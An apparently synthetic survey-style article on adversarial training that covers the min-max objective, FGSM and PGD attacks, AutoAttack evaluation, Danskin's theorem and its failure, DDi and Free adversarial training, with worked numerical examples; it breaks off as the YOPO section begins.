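# Methods for solving the min-max objective in adversarial training

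## The min-max objective and how its solutions are tested

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do not alter its answers. The algorithm looks for a damaging change to each training input and then adjusts the model's weights on the changed input, whereas ordinary training uses the inputs unchanged. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

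Adversarial examples are changed inputs that fool a model. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that an imperceptible, non-random change to a test image could switch a network's prediction. The same changed image often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabels a second image that people cannot tell from the first.

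### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Training looks for weights with a small average loss over the training set, which stands in for the expected loss over the distribution that produced the data:

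min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

This average does not account for the points around x, so a model can have almost no loss on a training image and a large loss on an image that is only slightly different.

The threat model is the set S of perturbations δ that an attacker may add to an input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it through a distance and a limit ε. The attacker may choose any valid input within ε of the original, and that input is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong after getting the original right. The most common distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, so every colour value may move up or down by up to 8 of its 255 steps.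 *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds the constraint that the result must remain a valid image, with all pixels between 0 and 1. A rotated photograph generally lies outside such a set, so robustness within the set does not imply robustness to rotation.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the threat model inside the training objective:

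min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches, for each example separately, for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, which is the problem of attacking a given network. The outer minimisation searches for weights that make this highest loss small on average. The formula is appealing because a low value amounts to a guarantee. If the cross-entropy at the worst allowed point is below log 2, or about 0.693, the model gives the correct label a probability above one half there, so no perturbation in S can change its prediction. This guarantee holds only if the loss is measured at the actual worst point.

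### The linear case

For a linear classifier the worst point has a formula. Let the model compute a score w·x + b and predict the label +1 or −1 by its sign. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), falls as the margin grows. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is a sum with one term per coordinate. With each coordinate free to move by at most ε, the attacker can treat the terms one at a time: setting δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ) costs the model ε|wᵢ|, and no allowed choice costs more. The worst margin is therefore

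y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Take w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1. The margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss 0.201. With ε = 0.1 the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.9, 0.6). The margin drops by 0.1 × 3 to 1.2, and the loss rises to 0.263.

This derivation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also uses it to explain why such tiny changes do so much harm. With n coordinates and an average absolute weight m, the score can shift by εmn, which grows with the dimension even though each coordinate still moves by at most ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with an average absolute weight of 0.02 and ε = 8/255 the shift can reach about 1.9, more than the margin in the example above. The paper's logistic regression for telling handwritten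 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed in this way with ε = 0.25.

Measuring the perturbation with a different distance changes only the norm of w in the formula. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) restates the general result that a perturbation of ℓp size at most r can lower a linear function's margin by up to r‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With a Euclidean limit of 0.1, the worst perturbation would lower the margin of 1.5 by 0.1 × √5, to about 1.28.

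The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty on large weights that statisticians add to a loss to prevent overfitting. Here, though, it is inside the loss, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its effect can fade once the model classifies an example confidently. Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, make the relation precise for generalised linear models. For small ε, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε‖w‖₁ times the average absolute slope of the loss. In the example that slope is 0.182, so the approximation gives 0.201 + 0.055 = 0.256, slightly under the exact 0.263.

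### Why a neural network has no such formula

A network passes its input through many layers, and its loss is generally non-concave in δ, so it can have many separate peaks inside S. A fast general algorithm for finding the highest peak is unlikely to exist. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that, for a large class of networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise), some weights make the inner maximisation NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites a related result that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest label-changing perturbation exactly. These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be easier. The outer problem is also hard because the loss is non-convex in θ.

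Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, although for neural networks it may have no saddle point. A saddle point, or pure Nash equilibrium, is a choice of weights θ and perturbations δ at which neither side gains by moving alone. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) explains that in adversarial training this means no other attack fools the current classifier better, and no other classifier does better against the current attack. If the loss were convex in θ and concave in δ, Sion's minimax theorem would make min-max equal to max-min, so it would not matter who moved first. In *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that the theorem fails for nonconvex–nonconcave problems, which may therefore have no saddle point.

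The order of minimization and maximization can change the resulting loss. For example, let L = (θ − δ)², where the model parameter θ and the attack δ both lie between −1 and 1. If θ is fixed first, its best value is 0, the attacker replies with δ = 1 or −1, and the min-max loss is 1. If δ is fixed first, setting θ = δ gives a max-min loss of 0. Alternating best replies never converges here, because δ = 1 leads to θ = 1, then δ = −1, then θ = −1, and then δ = 1 again.

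The first of these orders, in which the weights are chosen first, suits security because an attacker can study a model after its release. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) accordingly classes adversarial training as a sequential game. A global solution of the sequential problem exists for any continuous loss on closed and bounded sets, even without a saddle point, but finding it is again NP-hard in general. Luo and colleagues warn that a point that is stationary for both players need not minimise the worst-case loss.

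The deterministic game does not always have a pure equilibrium, so *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) lets both sides draw their choices from probability distributions. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that the gap between min-max and max-min vanishes when both sides randomise. In the toy game, an attacker who picks 1 or −1 with equal probability causes an expected loss of θ² + 1, which is at least 1 for any θ. Most adversarial training, however, produces a single deterministic network, for which the order of play still matters.

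### Two approximate attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear near x. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and applies the linear solution:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In the two-coordinate example, the gradient is (−0.365, 0.182) and its signs are (−1, +1), so FGSM lands on (0.9, 0.6), the exact worst point. For a network, FGSM takes one step based on a linear approximation of the loss, which may be inaccurate at the edge of S.

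Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient along the way. Despite its name it climbs the loss here:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is a step size, normally smaller than ε, and Π is the projection that returns a point to the allowed set. For an ℓ∞ limit, the projection moves any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the pixel range, to the nearest permitted value. The search often starts from a random point in S. The number in names like PGD-7 and PGD-20 is the number of steps taken.

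The objective is much older than these attacks. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose work in 1939 and 1945 on decisions that minimise the maximum risk later grew into robust optimisation. In *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021) credit Dalvi and colleagues (2004) and Lowd and Meek (2005) with the first game-theoretic versions for classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues later trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples, but each adversarial example took a lot of computation to generate. FGSM greatly reduced that computation. By training on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM-perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% or more. Huang and colleagues wrote down a min-max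 problem in 2015, Shaham and colleagues treated it as robust optimisation, and in 2017 Mądry and colleagues combined the saddle-point formulation with PGD in the training method that the next section covers.

### Why the attack in the test must be stronger

An attack returns one allowed perturbation, whose loss cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, so an approximate attack can only underestimate the inner maximum. Suppose an input has one coordinate, ε = 1, and the loss for a two-class model is 0.05 + 0.1δ + δ² − 0.5δ³. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1 and finds a loss of 0.65. The model still answers correctly there, because its answer is wrong only when the loss exceeds about 0.693. At δ = −1 the loss is 1.45 and the answer is wrong. PGD from δ = 0 also climbs to δ = 1, but from a random start below about −0.05 it would move to δ = −1 and find the error. Trying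 many points does not solve the problem in high dimensions. Luo and colleagues show that a maximum over sampled perturbations also lies below the true one, with an error that depends on how densely the samples cover the allowed set S, and the number of samples needed for good coverage rises steeply with the dimension.

Training makes this bias worse. The optimiser lowers the loss at the points the attack has found, which can happen because the true maximum falls or because the weights change so that the attack no longer finds it. The second case is called gradient masking. The training loss looks equally good in both cases, and so would the results of a test that used the training attack.

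Reports of results therefore need at least two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack, and it means little unless the attack and the threat model come with it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD-7 with ε = 8/255 and then attacked it in several ways:

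| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD-7 examples made on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | 45.8% |

The weights are the same in every row. All four accuracies under attack are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracy, so the lowest is the closest to it.

Even a long PGD run can fail, which Croce and Hein attribute to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, but it can push the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. As an alternative loss, they propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified input, it is minus the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the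 gap between the highest and third-highest. Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change this ratio, so (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) both give −0.5. To replace the fixed step size, they propose Auto-PGD, which starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.

AutoAttack, the usual test of robust accuracy, combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a DLR loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On a CIFAR-10 defence by Xiao and colleagues (2020), Auto-PGD alone left an accuracy of 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with the DLR loss,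 while Square Attack alone left 20.4%. FAB did not lower the accuracy from its clean value of 79.3%. The four attacks together left 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% reported in the defence's paper.

Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

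Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which uses it as a popular benchmark, cites the checklist by Carlini and colleagues (2019) that AutoAttack answers. The checklist calls for varied attacks, a check that they have converged, and adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence. AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble, so it cannot supply adaptive attacks. For this reason RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models by 2022, lists the best known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound requires a proof that the inner maximum stays below some limit. A later section covers the methods that compute such limits.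 For one network on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96% and the verified lower bound is 93.32%. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, Croce and Hein judged provable defences not yet competitive with adversarial training.

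## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

The training method of Mądry and colleagues attacks every training example with PGD and then updates the weights once, on the attacked examples. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course on optimisation, sets it out as a loop. With PGD as the attack, one pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
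2. For each example x with label y, pick a random perturbation δ inside the allowed set S.
3. With the weights fixed, improve δ by K PGD steps of size α.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, treating δ as a constant, and average it over the batch.
5. Move the weights against this average by the learning rate.

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on pixel values between 0 and 255. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times per batch, since each example gets a new random start the next time training reaches it.

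The linear classifier from the previous section gives a small example, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.1. With step size α = 0.05 and a random start at δ = (0.03, −0.02), the attack moves δ to (−0.02, 0.03), then to (−0.07, 0.08), then to (−0.12, 0.13), which the projection clips to (−0.1, 0.1). The loss there is 0.263, and its gradient with respect to w is (−0.208, −0.139). A gradient descent step with learning rate 1 changes the weights to (2.208, −0.861), which lowers the worst-case loss to 0.207.

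Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the input, and the weight update needs one more of each. With K attack steps, each update therefore takes K + 1 forward-backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training. This is 8 passes in the CIFAR-10 setting (K = 7) and 41 in the MNIST setting (K = 40), so a CIFAR-10 run that takes three hours with ordinary training would take about a day. A single-step attack reduces the number of passes to two but has side effects, which a later section covers.

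### The loss inside the allowed set

PGD stops at a local maximum of the loss, but the objective requires the global maximum over S. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 100,000 uniformly random starting points for each image and continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

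The final losses for any one image lay close together, without extreme outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. However, any two end points were about as far apart as one would expect of two random points in S, and the angle between them was close to 90 degrees. On the line joining two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, shows the same pattern, with perturbations from different starts staying clearly apart and their losses clustering around a value far above the clean loss.

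Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input will find a much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network trained to resist PGD would resist all first-order attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker limited to polynomial computing time can break it. They considered protection against first-order attacks broad enough for current practice because first-order methods solve most optimisation problems in machine learning.

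The experiment supports the conjecture less strongly than the number of restarts suggests. All 100,000 runs used the same algorithm, so they sampled only the maxima that this algorithm tends to reach. If the starting points that lead to some higher maximum make up a millionth of S, 100,000 random starts miss all of them with a probability of about 90%. Shares this small arise easily in high dimensions. A region half as wide as S in each of the 784 coordinates of an MNIST image fills only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the volume of S. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist and claim only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. The runs also maximized the cross-entropy loss, and a first-order attack on a different loss may find errors that they missed.

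### What the trained networks withstood

On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, accuracy fell as the attack on the trained network became more thorough:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, best of 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | 89.3% |

Running the 40-step attack from twenty starts instead of one lowered the model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, so the choice of start matters even when the final losses are similar. Part of the reason may be the step length. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the allowed interval can be 0.6 wide, in which case a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other.

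The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network from the previous section kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, the strongest attack tried on it. An ordinarily trained network of the same design was more accurate on clean images, at 95.2%, but kept only 3.5% under PGD-20. Smaller networks did worse with PGD training. A version of the CIFAR-10 network with layers a tenth as wide reached 79.4% on clean images and 43.7% under PGD-20. The smallest MNIST networks predicted one class for every image after PGD training, although ordinary training worked on them.

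Only three of the 32 filters in the first layer of the robust MNIST network were active. Each scaled the image and cut off everything below a threshold, which makes small changes to dark pixels harmless. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand and trained it in the standard way, PGD still made it misclassify every test image.

These were the best results of 2017, and later attacks lowered them only slightly, so the conjecture was roughly right for these networks. The lab had released its models with a public challenge and kept one network for each dataset secret. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, which optimises the perturbations of many inputs jointly, reduced accuracy to 88.56% on the secret MNIST network and 44.71% on the secret CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack's 44.0% on CIFAR-10 is similarly close to the original figure.

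### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 of the algorithm treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and will move when they do. The justification is a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that L is differentiable in θ, and that this gradient is continuous in θ and δ together. Then φ has a slope in every direction h, namely

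φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in D(θ) of h · ∇θL(θ, x + δ, y)

where D(θ) is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation δ* attains it, φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y).

A function of two numbers shows why the movement of δ* does not affect the slope with respect to θ. Let L = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −2 and 2. At θ = 1, L is largest at δ = 1, where it equals 0.5. If θ rises to 1.1 and δ stays at 1, L becomes 0.6. If δ also moves to its new best value, 1.1, L becomes 0.605. The extra 0.005 shrinks with the square of the change in θ, so it does not contribute to the slope. The theorem needs no derivative with respect to δ, so a derivative-free search can supply the perturbation just as well.

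Mądry and colleagues drew a corollary for the case of several maximisers. Let g be the weight gradient at any one of them, δ̄. They concluded that if g is nonzero, −g is a descent direction, so a small enough step along it lowers the worst-case loss φ. Their proof puts h = g into Danskin's formula. One of the terms in the maximum is g · g, so the slope of φ in the direction g is at least ‖g‖², which is positive. From this they inferred that φ falls along −g.

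### Why the corollary fails

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary. A step against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. Cevher, one of the paper's authors, locates the mistake in the proof's last inference. A directional derivative is one-sided, and a function with a kink can rise both along g and along −g. His simplest case is the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient 1, but decreasing θ, as gradient descent would, raises |θ|.

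In that case θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have worked. The corollary also fails at points where the loss can still fall. Take two weights, currently both 0, and two perturbations whose losses are tied at 1:

- perturbation A has the loss 1 + 3θ₁ + θ₂, with weight gradient (3, 1)
- perturbation B has the loss 1 − θ₁ + θ₂, with weight gradient (−1, 1)

Suppose the attack returns A. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (−0.3, −0.1). The loss at A drops to 0, but the loss at B rises to 1.2, which is now the worst case. A smaller learning rate t does not help, because the loss at B becomes 1 + 2t. If the attack returns B instead, the weights move to (0.1, −0.1) and the loss at A rises to 1.2. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers the loss at A but leaves the loss at B at exactly 1.

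Stepping against the shortest convex combination of the two gradients lowers both losses. The convex combinations, which are weighted averages with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, have the form (4λ − 1, 1). The shortest is (0, 1), at λ = 1/4, and a step of 0.1 against it moves the weights to (0, −0.1) and both losses to 0.9. In general, if v is the shortest convex combination of the gradients at the maximisers, every gradient g in the set satisfies g · v ≥ ‖v‖², so when v is nonzero, a small step along −v lowers the loss at every maximiser. If v is zero, no direction lowers all of these losses to first order, as with |θ| at 0.

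Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at realistic learning rates. If the loss at B starts at 0.99 instead of 1, A is the only maximiser, and Danskin's theorem guarantees that −(3, 1) is a descent direction. But the worst-case loss after a step in that direction is lowest at a learning rate of about 0.0008, and above 0.005 it is higher than before the step. In the restart experiments on networks, many distant peaks had almost equal loss. The experiments did not measure whether the weight gradients at these peaks conflict as (3, 1) and (−1, 1) do, and if the gradients don't conflict, the corollary's error does no harm.

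Even when the gradients conflict, later updates can correct a bad step. After the bad step in the example, the weights are (−0.3, −0.1) and B has the highest loss. The attack therefore selects B, and the next three updates follow B's gradient to (−0.2, −0.2), (−0.1, −0.3) and (0, −0.4). The worst-case loss falls from 1.2 to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Four steps along the shortest combination lead to the same point, with losses of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The points match because the attack selected A once and B three times, which over four updates gives the same mixture of one quarter A and three quarters B.

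### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues based a training algorithm, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on the shortest combination. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe its steps in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. The algorithm runs PGD from M different starting points to get M perturbed versions of the batch, and computes the weight gradient for each. It then looks for the shortest convex combination of these gradients, scales it to length 1 and steps in the opposite direction. S may contain infinitely many maximisers and DDi uses only M of them, so the guarantee of descent holds only under conditions that make the sample good enough.

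Finding the combination means solving a small quadratic problem with M unknowns, so most of the computation goes into the attacks. Running M attacks of K steps, each followed by a weight gradient, takes M(K + 1) forward-backward passes. With K = 7 and M = 10, each update takes 80 passes, compared with 8 for PGD training and one for ordinary training. The algorithm must also store M gradients in memory, each as large as the network.

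In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, training was more stable with DDi than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. The networks in this comparison were of the kind the theory covers, with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each unit's values by their mean and spread over the batch). With ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use, PGD training did better, and the paper does not explain why. Cevher concedes in his lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

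Raina and colleagues tested DDi on text classification by training DeBERTa, a language model of moderate size, to tell positive from negative film reviews. For adversarial training, they perturbed the vectors that represent the words. Under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, accuracy was 20.4% for the ordinarily trained model, 26.7% for the PGD-trained model and 61.1% for the DDi model. But the DDi model was also almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which masked its gradients. When Raina and colleagues divided its output scores by a constant while searching for adversarial texts, then gave those texts to the DDi model with its scores unscaled, its accuracy fell to 23.1%.

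They traced the overconfidence to the step that scales the gradient to length 1. With ordinary gradient clipping instead, average confidence on clean reviews fell back to about 97%. Adding the scaling step to ordinary training, without any attack, produced the same false gain, with accuracy of 53.0% before the correction and 21.4% after it, so combining gradients did not contribute to the apparent robustness. Longer attacks during training seemed to help. With M = 3, increasing the number of PGD steps from 3 to 7 raised corrected accuracy from 23.1% to 31.2%. Also raising M to 5 gave 29.9%, so additional maximisers showed no benefit.

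### When the attack stops below the global maximum

The corollary would fail even with a perfect attack. An imperfect attack adds a separate problem because it may return a point where the loss is below the maximum, which Danskin's theorem does not cover. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) stresses that a valid generalised gradient of φ requires at least one truly optimal perturbation, and that a wrong point can give a zero direction, which stalls gradient descent. For example, suppose one perturbation has the loss 1 + θ and another has the loss 0.5 + θ². At θ = 0 the worst-case loss is 1, and lowering θ would reduce it. If the attack returns the second perturbation, the gradient is 2θ = 0 and the weights do not move.

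The weights can also move in a harmful direction. Suppose B from the earlier example has a loss of 1, A has a loss of only 0.6, and PGD stops at A. A step with learning rate 0.05 lowers the loss at A to 0.1 but raises the true worst-case loss to 1.1. The training log would show a large improvement. DDi helps here only if at least one of its M runs reaches B. The only fix is a longer or more varied attack.

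Mądry and colleagues justify using local maxima by shrinking the allowed set S to a smaller set S′ around a local maximum, so that it is the global maximum within S′. The theorem then gives a descent direction for an attacker confined to S′, and if the point fools the network, the update at least reduces the loss at this adversarial example. This result is weaker than the objective requires because it does not limit the loss in the rest of S. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. It defends the method on practical grounds, since adversarial training gives good measured robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

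ReLU units violate another assumption, that the loss is differentiable everywhere in θ, because their output has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks form a set of measure zero, which training will practically never hit. This argument is reasonable for ReLU kinks, but extending it to ties between maximisers would be risky because minimising a maximum tends to drive the weights towards ties. In the example above, both routes ended at a point with equal losses.

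### What theory guarantees about convergence

The clearest guarantee is for losses that are convex in the weights for every fixed perturbation, such as the logistic loss of a linear classifier. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) relies on the facts that φ is then also convex and that its subgradients are exactly the gradients at all maximisers and their convex combinations. A subgradient g at θ satisfies φ(u) ≥ φ(θ) + g · (u − θ) for every u. A short enough step against the gradient at any single maximiser therefore brings the weights closer to the minimiser θ*, even if it raises the loss.

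The standard analysis of subgradient descent turns this into a bound. Let the starting weights lie within a distance R of θ*, let no gradient be longer than G, and let the learning rate η be constant. The lowest worst-case loss among the first T updates then exceeds the minimum by at most

R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2

The same argument covers an imperfect attack. If the attack always finds a loss within e of the maximum, the subgradient inequality holds with e subtracted from its right-hand side, and the bound grows by e. With R = G = 1, η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.01 for an exact attack and 0.31 for one that can fall short of the maximum by 0.3, and more training does not reduce the added 0.3.

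The guarantee applies when a new attack is computed before each small weight update. If the classifier and the attacker each play the best response to the other's last move, training can fail to converge even for a linear classifier. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a simple statistical model with robust and non-robust features. The same game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium, whose classifier is provably robust.

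When the loss is non-convex in the weights, one can still prove convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient of φ is zero, if the loss is smooth and strongly concave in δ. Strong concavity means that the loss curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere in S. The loss then has a single maximiser, PGD finds it quickly, and Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient of φ. The restart experiments found many distant peaks in the losses of the networks that Mądry and colleagues tested, so those losses are not strongly concave.

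Without such structure, the known results are mostly negative. In his slides, Cevher cites a proof that finding even an approximate local min-max point of a smooth function is PPAD-complete, which makes a fast general algorithm unlikely. He also cites a result showing that common min-max methods that update both players by gradient steps can converge, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to sets that contain no stationary point. Both results concern the worst function in a broad class, and training on real images may be much easier. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial training loss fall steadily on both datasets, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. However, their curves show only the loss at the points that PGD found.

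## Sharing gradients between the attack and the weight update

PGD training uses only the input gradient from each of its K attack passes and only the weight gradient from the final pass, though backpropagation can produce both at once for almost no extra computation. Two methods from 2019 use this to save passes. Free adversarial training updates the weights at every pass, and YOPO (You Only Propagate Once) replaces many full passes with passes through the first layer alone.

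### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, train on the same minibatch m times in a row. The perturbation δ is zero when training begins, and each of the m replays works as follows:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass at x + δ to get the gradients with respect to the weights and the input.
2. Move the weights against their gradient by the learning rate.
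3. Add ε · sign(input gradient) to δ and clip every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.

Each new minibatch starts with the δ left over from the previous one. To keep the total number of passes constant, Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m, the number of replays per minibatch, so 80 epochs become 10 when m = 8. Each weight update takes one pass, as in ordinary training, compared with 8 passes for PGD-7.

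The linear classifier example from the earlier sections has w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1. In Free training, the first pass, at δ = 0, changes the weights to (2.182, −0.909) and the perturbation to (−0.1, 0.1). The second pass, at the perturbed input (0.9, 0.6), changes the weights to (2.358, −0.792). These two passes lower the worst-case loss from 0.263 to 0.176, whereas three PGD steps and a weight update took four passes and lowered it to 0.207. The example slightly favors Free training because the signs of the weights did not change, so the perturbation computed from the old weights was still the worst one for the new weights.

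On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues compared several values of m with the PGD-7 network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
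| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

A larger m gives the attack more steps on each image, but each image then comes up less often. Shafahi and colleagues worried that the network might forget earlier minibatches in the meantime, so they also replayed minibatches in training without an attack. Clean accuracy dropped slightly for small m and drastically for large m. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stopped improving at about m = 8. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, it peaked at m = 4, with 43.5% under PGD-10 for ε = 2/255.

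The ImageNet runs took under 50 hours on four GPUs, whereas an earlier robust ImageNet model had needed 128 GPUs. But Free training produced a less robust model than PGD training did. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-50 had 32.8% accuracy under PGD-10 after Free training and 37.2% after PGD-2 training, which took about three and a half times as long. A ResNet-152 trained with Free training almost matched the PGD-trained ResNet-50, but it took 2.4 times as long to train as the Free-trained ResNet-50, which cancelled most of the time saved.

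The shared pass can also cause trouble with batch normalisation, which uses statistics of the current batch during training but running averages at test time. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, reports that reusing the gradients made training unstable. It conjectures that this happened because the attack used running averages while the weight update used batch statistics. Using batch statistics for both led to suspiciously high training accuracy, apparently because the network could pick up information about an image from the rest of its batch. Shuffling the images between batches prevented this.

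Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses it as its adversarial training method, and *SORA* (2026) includes it as a baseline with m = 8 and 10 epochs. A later section gives free training's score in a controlled 2026 benchmark.

### YOPO and the maximum principle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, treat the network as a dynamical system that moves forward one layer at a time. The state x₀ is the input, each layer computes the next state, and the weights are the controls:

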